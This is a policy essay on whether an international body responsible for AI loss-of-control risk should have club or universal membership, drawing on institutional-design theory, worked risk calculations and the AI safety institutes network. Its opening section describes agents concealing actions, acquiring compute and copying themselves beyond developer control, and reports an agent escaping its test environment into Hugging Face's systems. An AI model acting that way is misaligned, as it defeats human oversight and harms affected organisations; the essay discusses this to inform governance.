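# Club or universal membership for an international owner of catastrophic AI risk

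## What an international owner of catastrophic AI risk would do

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large, possibly irreversible harm. An international owner of that risk would be a body that governments make formally responsible for it. The body would watch for the danger, set or check the rules meant to reduce it, and convene states when it appears. In a well-known early proposal from spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee work on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

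The same paper argues that the search for a single institution had faded within a year, because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for any one body. Its alternative is a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and jobs. This argument is a good objection to one regulator for everything from chatbots to autonomous weapons, but it has less force against a body that answers for one named risk alongside many other institutions. States could assign that duty to an organisation they already have.

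### Loss of control

The catastrophic risk here is mainly loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, and from an ordinary fault, which an operator can end by switching the system off. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because companies now run them as agents. An agent receives a goal and takes a long series of actions on computers, often with no person approving each one. If training has left it pursuing something its developer did not intend, or if it finds a route to the goal that nobody foresaw, it may break into other systems, acquire more computing power or conceal its actions. At the extreme, it could copy itself onto machines its developer does not control, and shutting down the developer's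 own machines would no longer stop it.

A much milder case, far from a catastrophe, occurred in July 2026. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped its test environment and entered one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in a policy discussion that month spoke of a breach of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, which happened while OpenAI researchers were testing prerelease models.

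The damage from such a system need not occur in the country where its developer works. A company can rent computing power abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips even in overseas data centres. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it anywhere. A handful of countries build the most advanced systems, but, as the Carnegie Endowment observed, borders do not easily contain access to many of them. A runaway agent might also disrupt systems that cross borders, such as payment networks and cloud services. A state with no AI laboratory of its own may therefore suffer the harm.

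### Five tasks

The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. Joint research and sharing benefits are valuable, but a body could do both well and still leave nobody responsible for a runaway system. The other models reduce to five tasks that an owner of loss-of-control risk would have to perform.

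The owner would have to watch for danger by collecting incident reports, following what new models can do, and knowing where the most capable ones run. One proposal in the review, a Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others put forward in 2023, would keep a standardised incident database and a registry of crucial AI systems. The review also notes that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need because companies hold it, whereas climate scientists have rich data and understand the mechanisms they study fairly well.

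The owner would also set standards for what a developer must test before it releases a model, what safeguards it must have, and which test results count as a danger threshold. One threshold might be a model's demonstrated ability to copy itself to outside machines or to evade the people monitoring it. Standards can begin as voluntary norms and become binding later.

Verifying that developers keep the standards is a separate and more intrusive job because it requires access to models, test records and perhaps data centres. Even national governments struggle with it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that regulators largely depend on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which companies may give the government up to 30 days' access to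 a model before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. An international inspector would have to ask for access rights that the host government may not have.

When a model or an incident crosses a danger threshold, someone has to convene the states concerned. This requires governments to agree in advance on what the threshold is, who may declare that a system has crossed it, and which officials must respond.

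The owner would then coordinate a response. Governments might need to cut off computing power, isolate networks, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, and agree when it is safe to reconnect. Each step uses legal powers that belong to a particular state, so unless its members had given it powers of its own, the owner could coordinate these steps but not carry them out itself.

Which states need to be members depends on the task. Suppose a company in country A finds that one of its agents has copied itself onto rented servers in country B and is disrupting banks in country C. Country A has the laboratory and the test records, so its membership matters most for watching and verification. A few developer states could have written the testing standards without consulting B or C. But only B can order the servers shut down, and C may be the first to notice the disruption and the most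 eager to call a meeting, which A might prefer to delay. A body made up only of developer states could write good standards and inspect the company, but no member could order the servers shut down. If B and C belonged and A did not, members could meet within hours but would know almost nothing about the agent.

### Membership, voting and coverage

A club limits its membership by shared values, technical capability or invitation. One example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. *International AI Institutions* lists it with the G20 and the OECD among the smaller "clubs" that can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on much. A universal forum, such as those of the United Nations, is open to any sovereign state.

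A club and a universal forum differ in their admission rules, so a universal forum can stay small for years if states choose not to join. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, has far fewer members than the UN but is universal in this sense. When China first proposed it, a foreign ministry official described membership as open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

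Arguments about who should belong often become arguments about two other matters. The first is voting. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process may reduce AI negotiations to the lowest common denominator. This objection concerns the decision rule as much as the number of members. If a universal body decided by majority, no single state could veto a decision, though outvoted states might ignore it. A club that requires unanimity can also deadlock.

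The other matter is coverage, meaning whose activity the rules apply to. A state can belong to a body without adopting all its texts. The United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in July 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment noted that by March 2024 it had still not adopted the agency's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Coverage can also extend beyond members, for instance when a large market requires foreign companies to meet its rules before selling there. However, Chatham House finds that the EU's supposed power to set the world's standards has yet to materialise in AI.

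States join international bodies, but private companies build most frontier models. A state's membership therefore restrains a company only if its government has, and uses, the domestic authority to do so.

### The candidates in December 2026

Several existing bodies do some of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links government bodies that study and test advanced models. The UN has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Tanner and colleagues describe in detail. China ratified WAICO's founding agreement in November 2026. WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States and China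 agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Body | Members | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in November 2024; China does not belong | Developing ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Reporting each year on the evidence |
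| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Discussing AI governance |
| WAICO | 38 founding members; open to any state | Promoting AI cooperation and capacity building |
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Exchanging views on AI risks and benefits |

None of them owns the risk of losing control of AI. The scientific panel comes closest to monitoring it, but it reports only once a year. In its first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the panel estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control are lagging behind. At that pace, capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual reports, so the reports can inform policy but are too infrequent to serve as an alarm. The panel's co-chairs also chose not to recommend policies because they feared that doing so would politicise the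 evidence. That is a reasonable choice for a scientific body, but it leaves someone else to set standards.

The Global Dialogue is not that owner, at least for now, because the UN General Assembly has given it a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. WAICO is not that owner either. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that WAICO's founding agreement includes the aim of developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but the ministry's spokesperson said its work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. The Network has technical staff close to the problem, but it has no authority to inspect a developer or to summon governments in an emergency.

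The US-China channel is most relevant to convening. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way to alert the other side to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left unclear who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the summit, AsiaOne reported, Bessent singled out an AI agreement on a different subject, that humans should take part in any major military decision. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders' goodwill may not be enough here because their endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies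 that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

Chatham House similarly considers no international institution well suited to handling a global AI crisis. It suspects that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than cooperating. If so, governments may end up choosing the owner's members in a hurry, which is a reason to think the choice through beforehand.

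An international owner of catastrophic AI risk could be a small group of capable or like-minded states, or a body that every state may join. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment thought that some kinds of AI cooperation might be feasible only in narrow coalitions that share values, have the relevant capabilities or can move faster. The better choice for loss of control depends partly on how much stricter rules can be when fewer governments must accept them, and on how much dangerous activity would then fall outside those rules. It also depends on whether the states that build frontier models would join, on what terms, and whether members could influence what happens beyond their borders. A small group may get better access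 to models and act sooner, but the states it excludes may see little reason to follow its rules or to help when an uncontrolled system turns up on their servers. A small council within a wide membership might combine some advantages of each, provided that powerful states accepted its authority and other states trusted it.

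## Why few members can agree on more, and many can cover more

The main argument for a club is depth (how far a body's rules cut the risk), and the main argument for a universal forum is breadth (how much of the risk lies within its members). Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about whether an international body must give up some of one to gain the other. Most of their examples come from trade, arms control and pollution, and some of their conclusions apply to loss of control over AI better than others.

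### When states restrict membership

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, and that negotiation becomes slower and more cumbersome as the number of participants grows. They offer three conjectures about membership, each predicting how one feature of a problem will affect the choice of members if nothing else changes.

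One conjecture is that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem gets worse. An enforcement problem exists when a state can gain by breaking an agreement that leaves everyone better off. Larger groups find it harder to sustain cooperation, and punishing a violator can hurt the members who complied. If one of three states in a treaty violates it, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.

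Loss of control has a severe enforcement problem. A developer that skips a month of safety tests can release its model a month earlier, and regulators who rely on its own reports may not notice. This favours a small owner whose members can watch each other closely. But even in a small owner, if one member let its companies drop their safeguards, the others could hardly retaliate in the usual way by dropping theirs, since that would add to the danger they all face. They would need some other penalty, such as a trade restriction. Koremenos and colleagues also expect states with severe enforcement problems to centralise monitoring and to link the issue to other issues. Restricting membership is only one possible response, and a universal body with good inspectors might enforce its rules better than a club without them.

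Another conjecture is that when states are unsure what other governments really want, they restrict membership and use demanding entry terms as a test. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own, and the military alliance NATO requires political and military reforms. A government that does not share the organisation's aims will usually be unwilling to make such changes. If the terms are easy to meet, joining reveals little about a government's aims.

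An owner of AI risk could require each applicant to admit foreign evaluators to its laboratories. Accepting would be a serious concession for a state with frontier developers, and so would be evidence of its commitment. But a state with no such laboratory gives up nothing by agreeing, so its signature is weak evidence of how it would behave if it acquired one. The requirement could also exclude a government that is very worried about loss of control but refuses inspectors because it fears they would steal commercial or military secrets.

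The remaining conjecture favours wide membership. It holds that states include more members as the distribution problem grows, meaning they disagree more sharply over how to divide the burdens and benefits of cooperation. Two rivals bargaining alone may each treat the other's gain as a loss. Additional members weaken this rivalry and make more trades possible, because a state that does badly in its bargain with one partner can do well with another.

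In AI, the states with frontier companies would bear most of the losses from slower development, while other states might want technology or money in return for their help. A wide membership makes such trades easier. It may not ease the rivalry between the United States and China, because a hundred new members with very little computing power would barely change how the two countries compare.

The conjectures therefore conflict when applied to loss of control, because weak enforcement and mistrust favor a small body while the dispute over costs favors a larger one. The conjectures are also predictions about what states will choose, which may not be what reduces the risk most. Koremenos and colleagues do give one practical reason to include more states, which is that outsiders might evade or undermine the rules.

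### Starting small and admitting others later

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) examines the standards for admission to international bodies, and how quickly and in what order states join. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) presents a simplified, eleven-state version of their model that is easy to adapt to AI.

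Suppose eleven states disagree about how many weeks of safety tests a developer must complete before releasing a frontier model. The most cautious state wants eleven weeks, the next wants ten, and so on down to one. Members choose a single binding rule by simple majority. They adopt the median member's preference, because a majority would vote down anything longer or shorter. The rule is six weeks if all eleven states belong, but nine if only the five most cautious do.

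Downs and his co-authors infer that the most committed states should found the body and admit others once they are willing to accept strict rules. A state that comes to accept the nine-week rule can then join without weakening it, whereas as a founder it would have voted for a weaker one.

The example does not prove that the small body is better because, as Gilligan notes, exclusion secures deeper cooperation from some states but forgoes any from the rest. In the example, five states adopt nine weeks and six have no obligation.

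The world trade system offers some evidence about the effects of adding members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), explains that a trade-off between deeper agreement and wider membership can develop over time even if none existed at first. Both bodies make decisions by consensus, which may become harder as more states join. Quantitative research has found that each had its largest effect on trade when it had the fewest members, and that the effect eventually became statistically insignificant.

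Growth in membership may not be the whole explanation. According to Gilligan, many of GATT's later members were former colonies that joined almost automatically. If so, lax admission terms could be as much to blame as size, which would support the advice of Downs and his co-authors to admit states only when they are ready.

Starting with the most willing states and admitting others later has two weaknesses for AI. First, it may be too slow. If a club spent three years persuading a hesitant government, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would double at least five times in that period, at the pace the UN's scientific panel reported. Second, the most reluctant state would join last, even if it had some of the most capable laboratories and the founders needed it more than any other member.

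### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties have no such requirement. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different greenhouse gas emission limits for different members.

In Gilligan's own model, each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself and would prefer the others not to pollute at all. One state proposes a treaty that names the states invited and sets a pollution limit for each. An invited state accepts if the treaty is at least as good for it as rejecting the offer and waiting for another. Each member must also do better by complying than by cheating and then suffering while the others temporarily return to their old pollution levels. Because limits can differ, the proposer can offer a reluctant state a looser limit without relaxing anyone else's.

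For example, if four states emit 1 unit each without a treaty and a fifth emits 2, the total is 6.

| | Treaty among the first four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the next three states | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 3.465 | 2.182 |

The wider treaty is better even though the fifth state makes the smallest proportional cut. That cut benefits the other states, so the proposer can ask three of them to do more in return. The proposer does slightly less, but this doesn't cancel the gain.

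Gilligan acknowledges that this result depends on the model's requirement that every invited state accept before any treaty takes effect. The fifth state would rather stay out and enjoy the others' cuts, but it joins because refusing would only prolong the negotiations. A state that refused to join an AI treaty usually could not stop the others from going ahead.

The argument works well for states without frontier developers. Brazil, for example, could promise to name an emergency contact and to shut down rented servers that host a runaway agent. It could join on those terms without American companies' testing duties being made lighter.

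This argument is much less convincing for two states that compete at the frontier. In the model, governments care about each other's pollution but not about who is ahead. In practice, American companies would object strongly if they had to test for nine weeks while Chinese rivals could release after two, and Chinese companies would object to the reverse. Each government would probably demand equal terms, and the trade-off returns once all members must have equal terms.

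Some rules also work only if they are the same for everyone. Gilligan gives the example of a currency union, which can have only one money supply. The threshold for declaring an AI emergency is similar. If members use different thresholds, they may spend the first hours of an incident arguing about whether it is an emergency. An owner could therefore admit most of the world without making its rules much shallower, but admitting a second frontier power might make them a good deal shallower.

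### Why safety is not a club good

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analyses goods that a group can share among its members and keep from everyone else, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded, so the club has a best size. Koremenos and colleagues use this idea to support their conjecture about enforcement, arguing that states have a reason to accept the terms of membership if only members enjoy the benefits of cooperation. A military alliance is a reasonably good example because it can refuse to defend a country that has not joined.

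A club cannot limit safety from an AI catastrophe to its members. If its rules prevent an agent from escaping, states that did nothing to help are just as safe from that agent as the members are. Protecting one more country also leaves no less protection for the rest. Koremenos and colleagues compare alliances with the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where preventing free riding is virtually impossible. They also cite the political scientist Robert Pahre's point that restricting membership is suboptimal when the benefit is strictly a public good.

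Members of a club may agree on stricter rules than a universal body would, and follow them more faithfully. But states outside the club also benefit from the lower risk, so that benefit alone will not persuade them to join. An owner organized as a club therefore needs separate benefits that it can withhold from non-members.

In Gilligan's example, the fifth state scores −0.739 on the model's scale of satisfaction if it joins and −0.549 if the other four make a treaty without it. A separate benefit would have to be worth more than 0.19 on that scale to make joining the better choice. For AI, this might be privileged access to advanced chips, new models or joint research.

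Some benefits would be dangerous to withhold from non-members. If a club kept its incident warnings to itself, an AI agent could spread through servers in unwarned states and then return to attack the members. Withholding software patches for the flaws such an agent exploits would create the same danger. Commercial privileges are better to withhold because the loss falls mainly on the state that stays out, though that state may respond by developing its own chips and models, possibly with fewer safeguards.

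### Is loss of control a weakest-link problem?

An international body may need every state as a member to work if one careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this kind of problem its standard form in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, circular island divided into wedges, where each owner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the weakest contribution determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a best-shot problem, such as several missile batteries firing at one incoming warhead, where only the most successful effort matters.

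Scott Barrett later applied these categories to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His main weakest-link example is the eradication of smallpox. While the disease was spreading in any country, it could return to the others, so the campaign did not succeed until health workers stopped it in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Other countries therefore had a strong reason to help pay for vaccination in the places least able to afford it.

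Preventing loss of control at the laboratory only partly resembles this. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 9.6%. If nine of them eliminate their risk and the tenth does nothing, the chance falls to 1%, whereas raising nine of the ten dikes on Hirshleifer's island would achieve nothing. A body that misses one developer can still remove most of the risk, unless that developer is far more dangerous than the others.

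Containment comes closer to the weakest-link case. Once an agent has escaped, one country that cannot or will not shut down its servers may be enough to keep it running, however quickly the others act. The comparison is imperfect because a country with few advanced chips would limit what the agent could do. Technical research is partly a best-shot case. If one laboratory found a reliable way to keep advanced systems under control and shared it, every country could benefit.

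The smallpox precedent is also too encouraging in one respect. No government gained anything from having smallpox, so the countries that lagged behind mostly lacked money and staff. A government that lets its companies skip safeguards may be hoping to win a race, in which case aid would do little to change its mind.

Prevention can thus tolerate more gaps in membership than containment can. For prevention, it makes sense to ask how large the gaps are.

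### A worked example

A simple formula combines breadth and depth:

risk removed = s × e

Here s is the share of the risk that members account for, and e is the fraction by which the rules cut that share. If members account for half of the risk and the rules cut their share by half, the body removes a quarter of the total.

Nobody has measured s for loss of control, so computing power has to serve as a rough substitute. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The value of e used here, 0.9, is invented for illustration.

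A club of every state except China would cover 85% of the computing power and remove 76.5% of the risk (0.85 × 0.9). No club without China could remove more with such rules, and a group of like-minded states would probably be smaller. A club of only the United States and China would remove more of the risk, 81%, because it would cover 90% of the computing power.

A universal body has an s of 1, so the risk it removes is e. It beats the club without China only if its rules cut risk by more than 76.5%, and the American-Chinese pair only if they cut risk by more than 81%. If universal negotiations produced rules that cut risk by half, either club would remove far more risk.

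The comparison favors the pair because it assumes that two rivals would accept rules as strict as a group of allies would. If the allies' rules still cut risk by 90%, the pair does better only if its own rules cut risk by more than 85%. At 70%, the pair would remove 0.63.

In this formula, the total also depends heavily on whether members can have different obligations. Suppose that China joined all the other states on weaker terms, which cut the risk within China by 50%, and that nobody else's obligations changed. The total would rise from 0.765 to 0.84. If the other states insisted on equal terms and everyone agreed to a 50% cut, the total would instead fall to 0.5.

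So far the example has assumed that no risky activity moves in response to the rules. In reality, some may shift from member states to states outside the rules, which is called leakage. If 20% of the members' risky activity leaked, the club without China would remove only 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.612. Leakage of 20% is a severe assumption, at least in the short run, because activity equal to 17% of the world total would have to move to China, which starts with only 15% of the computing power. Members could also try to limit leakage, for instance through controls on chips.

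Activity outside the club may also be more dangerous, perhaps because developers there lack the members' safety methods. If each unit of computing outside is twice as risky, and nothing leaks, China's 15% counts as 30. The members' share of the risk is 85 out of 115, or about 0.739, and the club removes about 0.665 of the total risk. If activity also leaks, and becomes twice as risky when it moves, the club removes only 0.384.

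| Assumption | Every state but China | United States and China alone |
|---|---|---|
| No leakage, equal risk everywhere | 0.765 | 0.81 |
| 20% of members' activity leaks | 0.612 | 0.648 |
| Outside computing is twice as risky | 0.665 | 0.736 |
| Both | 0.384 | 0.425 |

Each column treats the states outside that club as the riskier ones. A universal body would do better than the club if its rules cut risk by more than the figure in the table. In the worst case for the clubs, fairly modest universal rules would be enough, provided every state joined and applied them.

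### Why computing power is a poor measure of risk

The figures for s are much less reliable than two-digit percentages suggest. The United Nations report took them from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who collected public information on about 500 systems up to March 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the shares by country are broadly representative.

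The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate has continued, capacity is now about eight times what it was in March 2025, and most of the world's AI computing power is newer than the data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. With that figure, a club of every state except China would remove 0.801 instead of 0.765.

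Location is a further difficulty. Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's host country does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Counting by owner raises different problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals in *AI Chip Owners*, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* adds that the totals also exclude foreign cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. A Chinese developer renting servers in a member state would be only partly within the club's reach.

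More fundamentally, chips are not equally dangerous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. The formula counts a data centre that recommends videos the same as one of equal size that trains autonomous agents. It also leaves out how careful a developer is, although a cautious company with a million chips may be less dangerous than a reckless one with a hundred thousand.

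Counting models gives a rather different result. According to the United Nations report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. This measure is also flawed, since a notable model need not be dangerous. But if each country's share of models equaled its share of the risk, China's share would be about 33%, and a club of every other state with the same rules would remove only 0.606 of the risk. The case for a club without China therefore depends heavily on which measure is more accurate. The American-Chinese pair would remove 0.791, almost as much as before, so the case for it depends much more on whether the two governments could agree on strict rules.

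## Admission rules and China's absence from the safety institutes' network

The network of government AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members. China was not one of them, although its companies were already developing advanced models. An international owner of loss-of-control risk would also have to decide whether to admit China, and it would first need a rule for admitting any member.

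### Three gates

A body can admit states because they share certain values, because they have certain technical capabilities, or simply because they are states.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, give the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) as an example of a values gate, which admits states according to their political values. A group of mostly advanced economies launched GPAI in 2020 and defined it by human rights and shared democratic values. Governments that trust each other's intentions can exchange sensitive findings more easily. But a values gate is a poor way to find the states where AI might escape control, because it would admit a democracy with no AI laboratories and exclude an authoritarian state with several. It also reveals little about a government's attitude to safety, since a democracy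 may oppose mandatory testing.

A membership rule based on AI capability would admit both the United States and China, but exclude most of the states that could suffer from an accident in another country's laboratory. The founders would have to specify which capability counts, since in November 2024 China could build advanced models but had no national institute for testing them. The body should admit states that build such models if it aims to cover the sources of the risk, or states that can test them if it mainly needs competent evaluators. Either way, it would have to revise its membership as more countries gained the capability.

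If a body has no admission requirements beyond statehood, any sovereign state may join. No state can then complain of being shut out, but the body cannot select members for their willingness to accept strict rules, and a government that wants weak rules has a say in writing them. An open body may also lack the states it most needs, since they are free to stay away.

Some clubs have no fixed admission rule and invite the members they want. This is quick and lets them weigh trust against capability in each case, but an outsider cannot know what it would have to do to qualify.

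### A study of fifteen AI bodies and agreements

Guey and colleagues examined whether a body's admission rule goes together with its priorities. They picked fifteen prominent instruments of AI governance, some of them organisations and others declarations or laws, and coded each from a public document. They gave every instrument a breadth score from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also scored its emphasis on various principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores in an index:

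orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a text devoted entirely to rights and safety, to +3. Ten of the fifteen scored as follows.

| Instrument or body | Entry, as coded | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
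| The Network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open | +2.0 | 1.00 |

All four bodies that screen members by shared values score −1 or lower. The open ones, including a 2023 Chinese initiative that scored +1.5, all score 0 or higher. The study concludes that the bodies that screen are also the ones that lean towards rights and safety. If this were true in general, an owner of loss-of-control risk would have a reason to screen its members, because an open body might spend its time on other subjects.

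The scores only weakly support that inference. The index counts rights and safety together, so a text could score −1 by emphasising human rights and never mentioning runaway AI. The index also subtracts, so the UN's score of 0 could come from emphasising both safety and development or neither. The OECD and the Bletchley summit have the same score of −1 as the Network under different admission rules, and China took part in the summit and signed its declaration. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, also restricts its membership, yet its statement scores +2.

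Guey and colleagues also studied only fifteen cases, while an earlier inventory of the field covered more than a hundred institutions. They chose the cases to represent four blocs, which may make the blocs look more distinct than they are. They scored the cases themselves and had not formally tested whether other coders would agree. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose scholars are prominent in China's AI diplomacy.

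The study's scores for WAICO are based on official statements about its intended design, because the draft dates from June 2026. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The study had predicted that members would come mainly from developing countries with little presence in Western-led bodies. The founders named in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon, mostly fit that prediction.

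The study's label for the Network is debatable as well. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets no values test or other condition for joining. It includes a promise to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". In practice, the founders seem to have chosen members by invitation.

### The Network from Seoul to Seoul

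The Network grew out of a series of AI summits. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan, Guest and Araujo compare this list with the Seoul signatories in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Kenya was new, and Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part in San Francisco only through the EU.

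The members planned to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but they accepted no binding duties, and the mission statement repeatedly limits their plans to what is "appropriate". Adan and colleagues observed at the time that the Network had no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and thought it was better understood as a gathering than an organisation.

The United States was the Network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), but it soon became less enthusiastic about AI safety institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the United States had committed $11 million to the Network. It had planned to send $3.8 million of this through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration then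 largely dismantled. In June 2025 the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development.

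The membership, by contrast, did not change. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July, lists the same ten members as the founding statement. The United States remains a member, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 but is not on the list, so being a democracy with a safety institute does not guarantee membership.

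The Network's recent work is technical. Its members have tested models jointly and agreed on some principles for evaluations, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. For example, evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and consider how a model performs in different languages. The members did not agree on how much information evaluators should share. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network presented its first guide to best practice, written for independent evaluators, and agreed to work next on problems such as testing agents.

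This work is useful, but a small membership is supposed to make deeper cooperation possible. The ten members have no common limit on what a developer may release and no agreed threshold for an emergency. The guide is public, so Chinese evaluators can read it. The Network has therefore lost some breadth through China's absence without gaining stricter rules. A defender of the small group could reply that rules have to wait for reliable measurements, and that ten institutes on good terms will develop those sooner than a larger group whose members trust each other less.

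### Why China was absent

The reasons for China's absence from the San Francisco meeting remain unclear. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, records the explanations that observers were discussing in private. China may have been slow to set up an institute, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

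China had no national institute in November 2024. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest describe new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competing for the national role. The Beijing body called itself "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute that October. This rivalry probably delayed China, but it cannot fully explain China's absence from the network, because Australia and Kenya were invited without having institutes. China had also decided not to sign the Seoul statement, but that was not necessarily a barrier, since Kenya had not signed it either.

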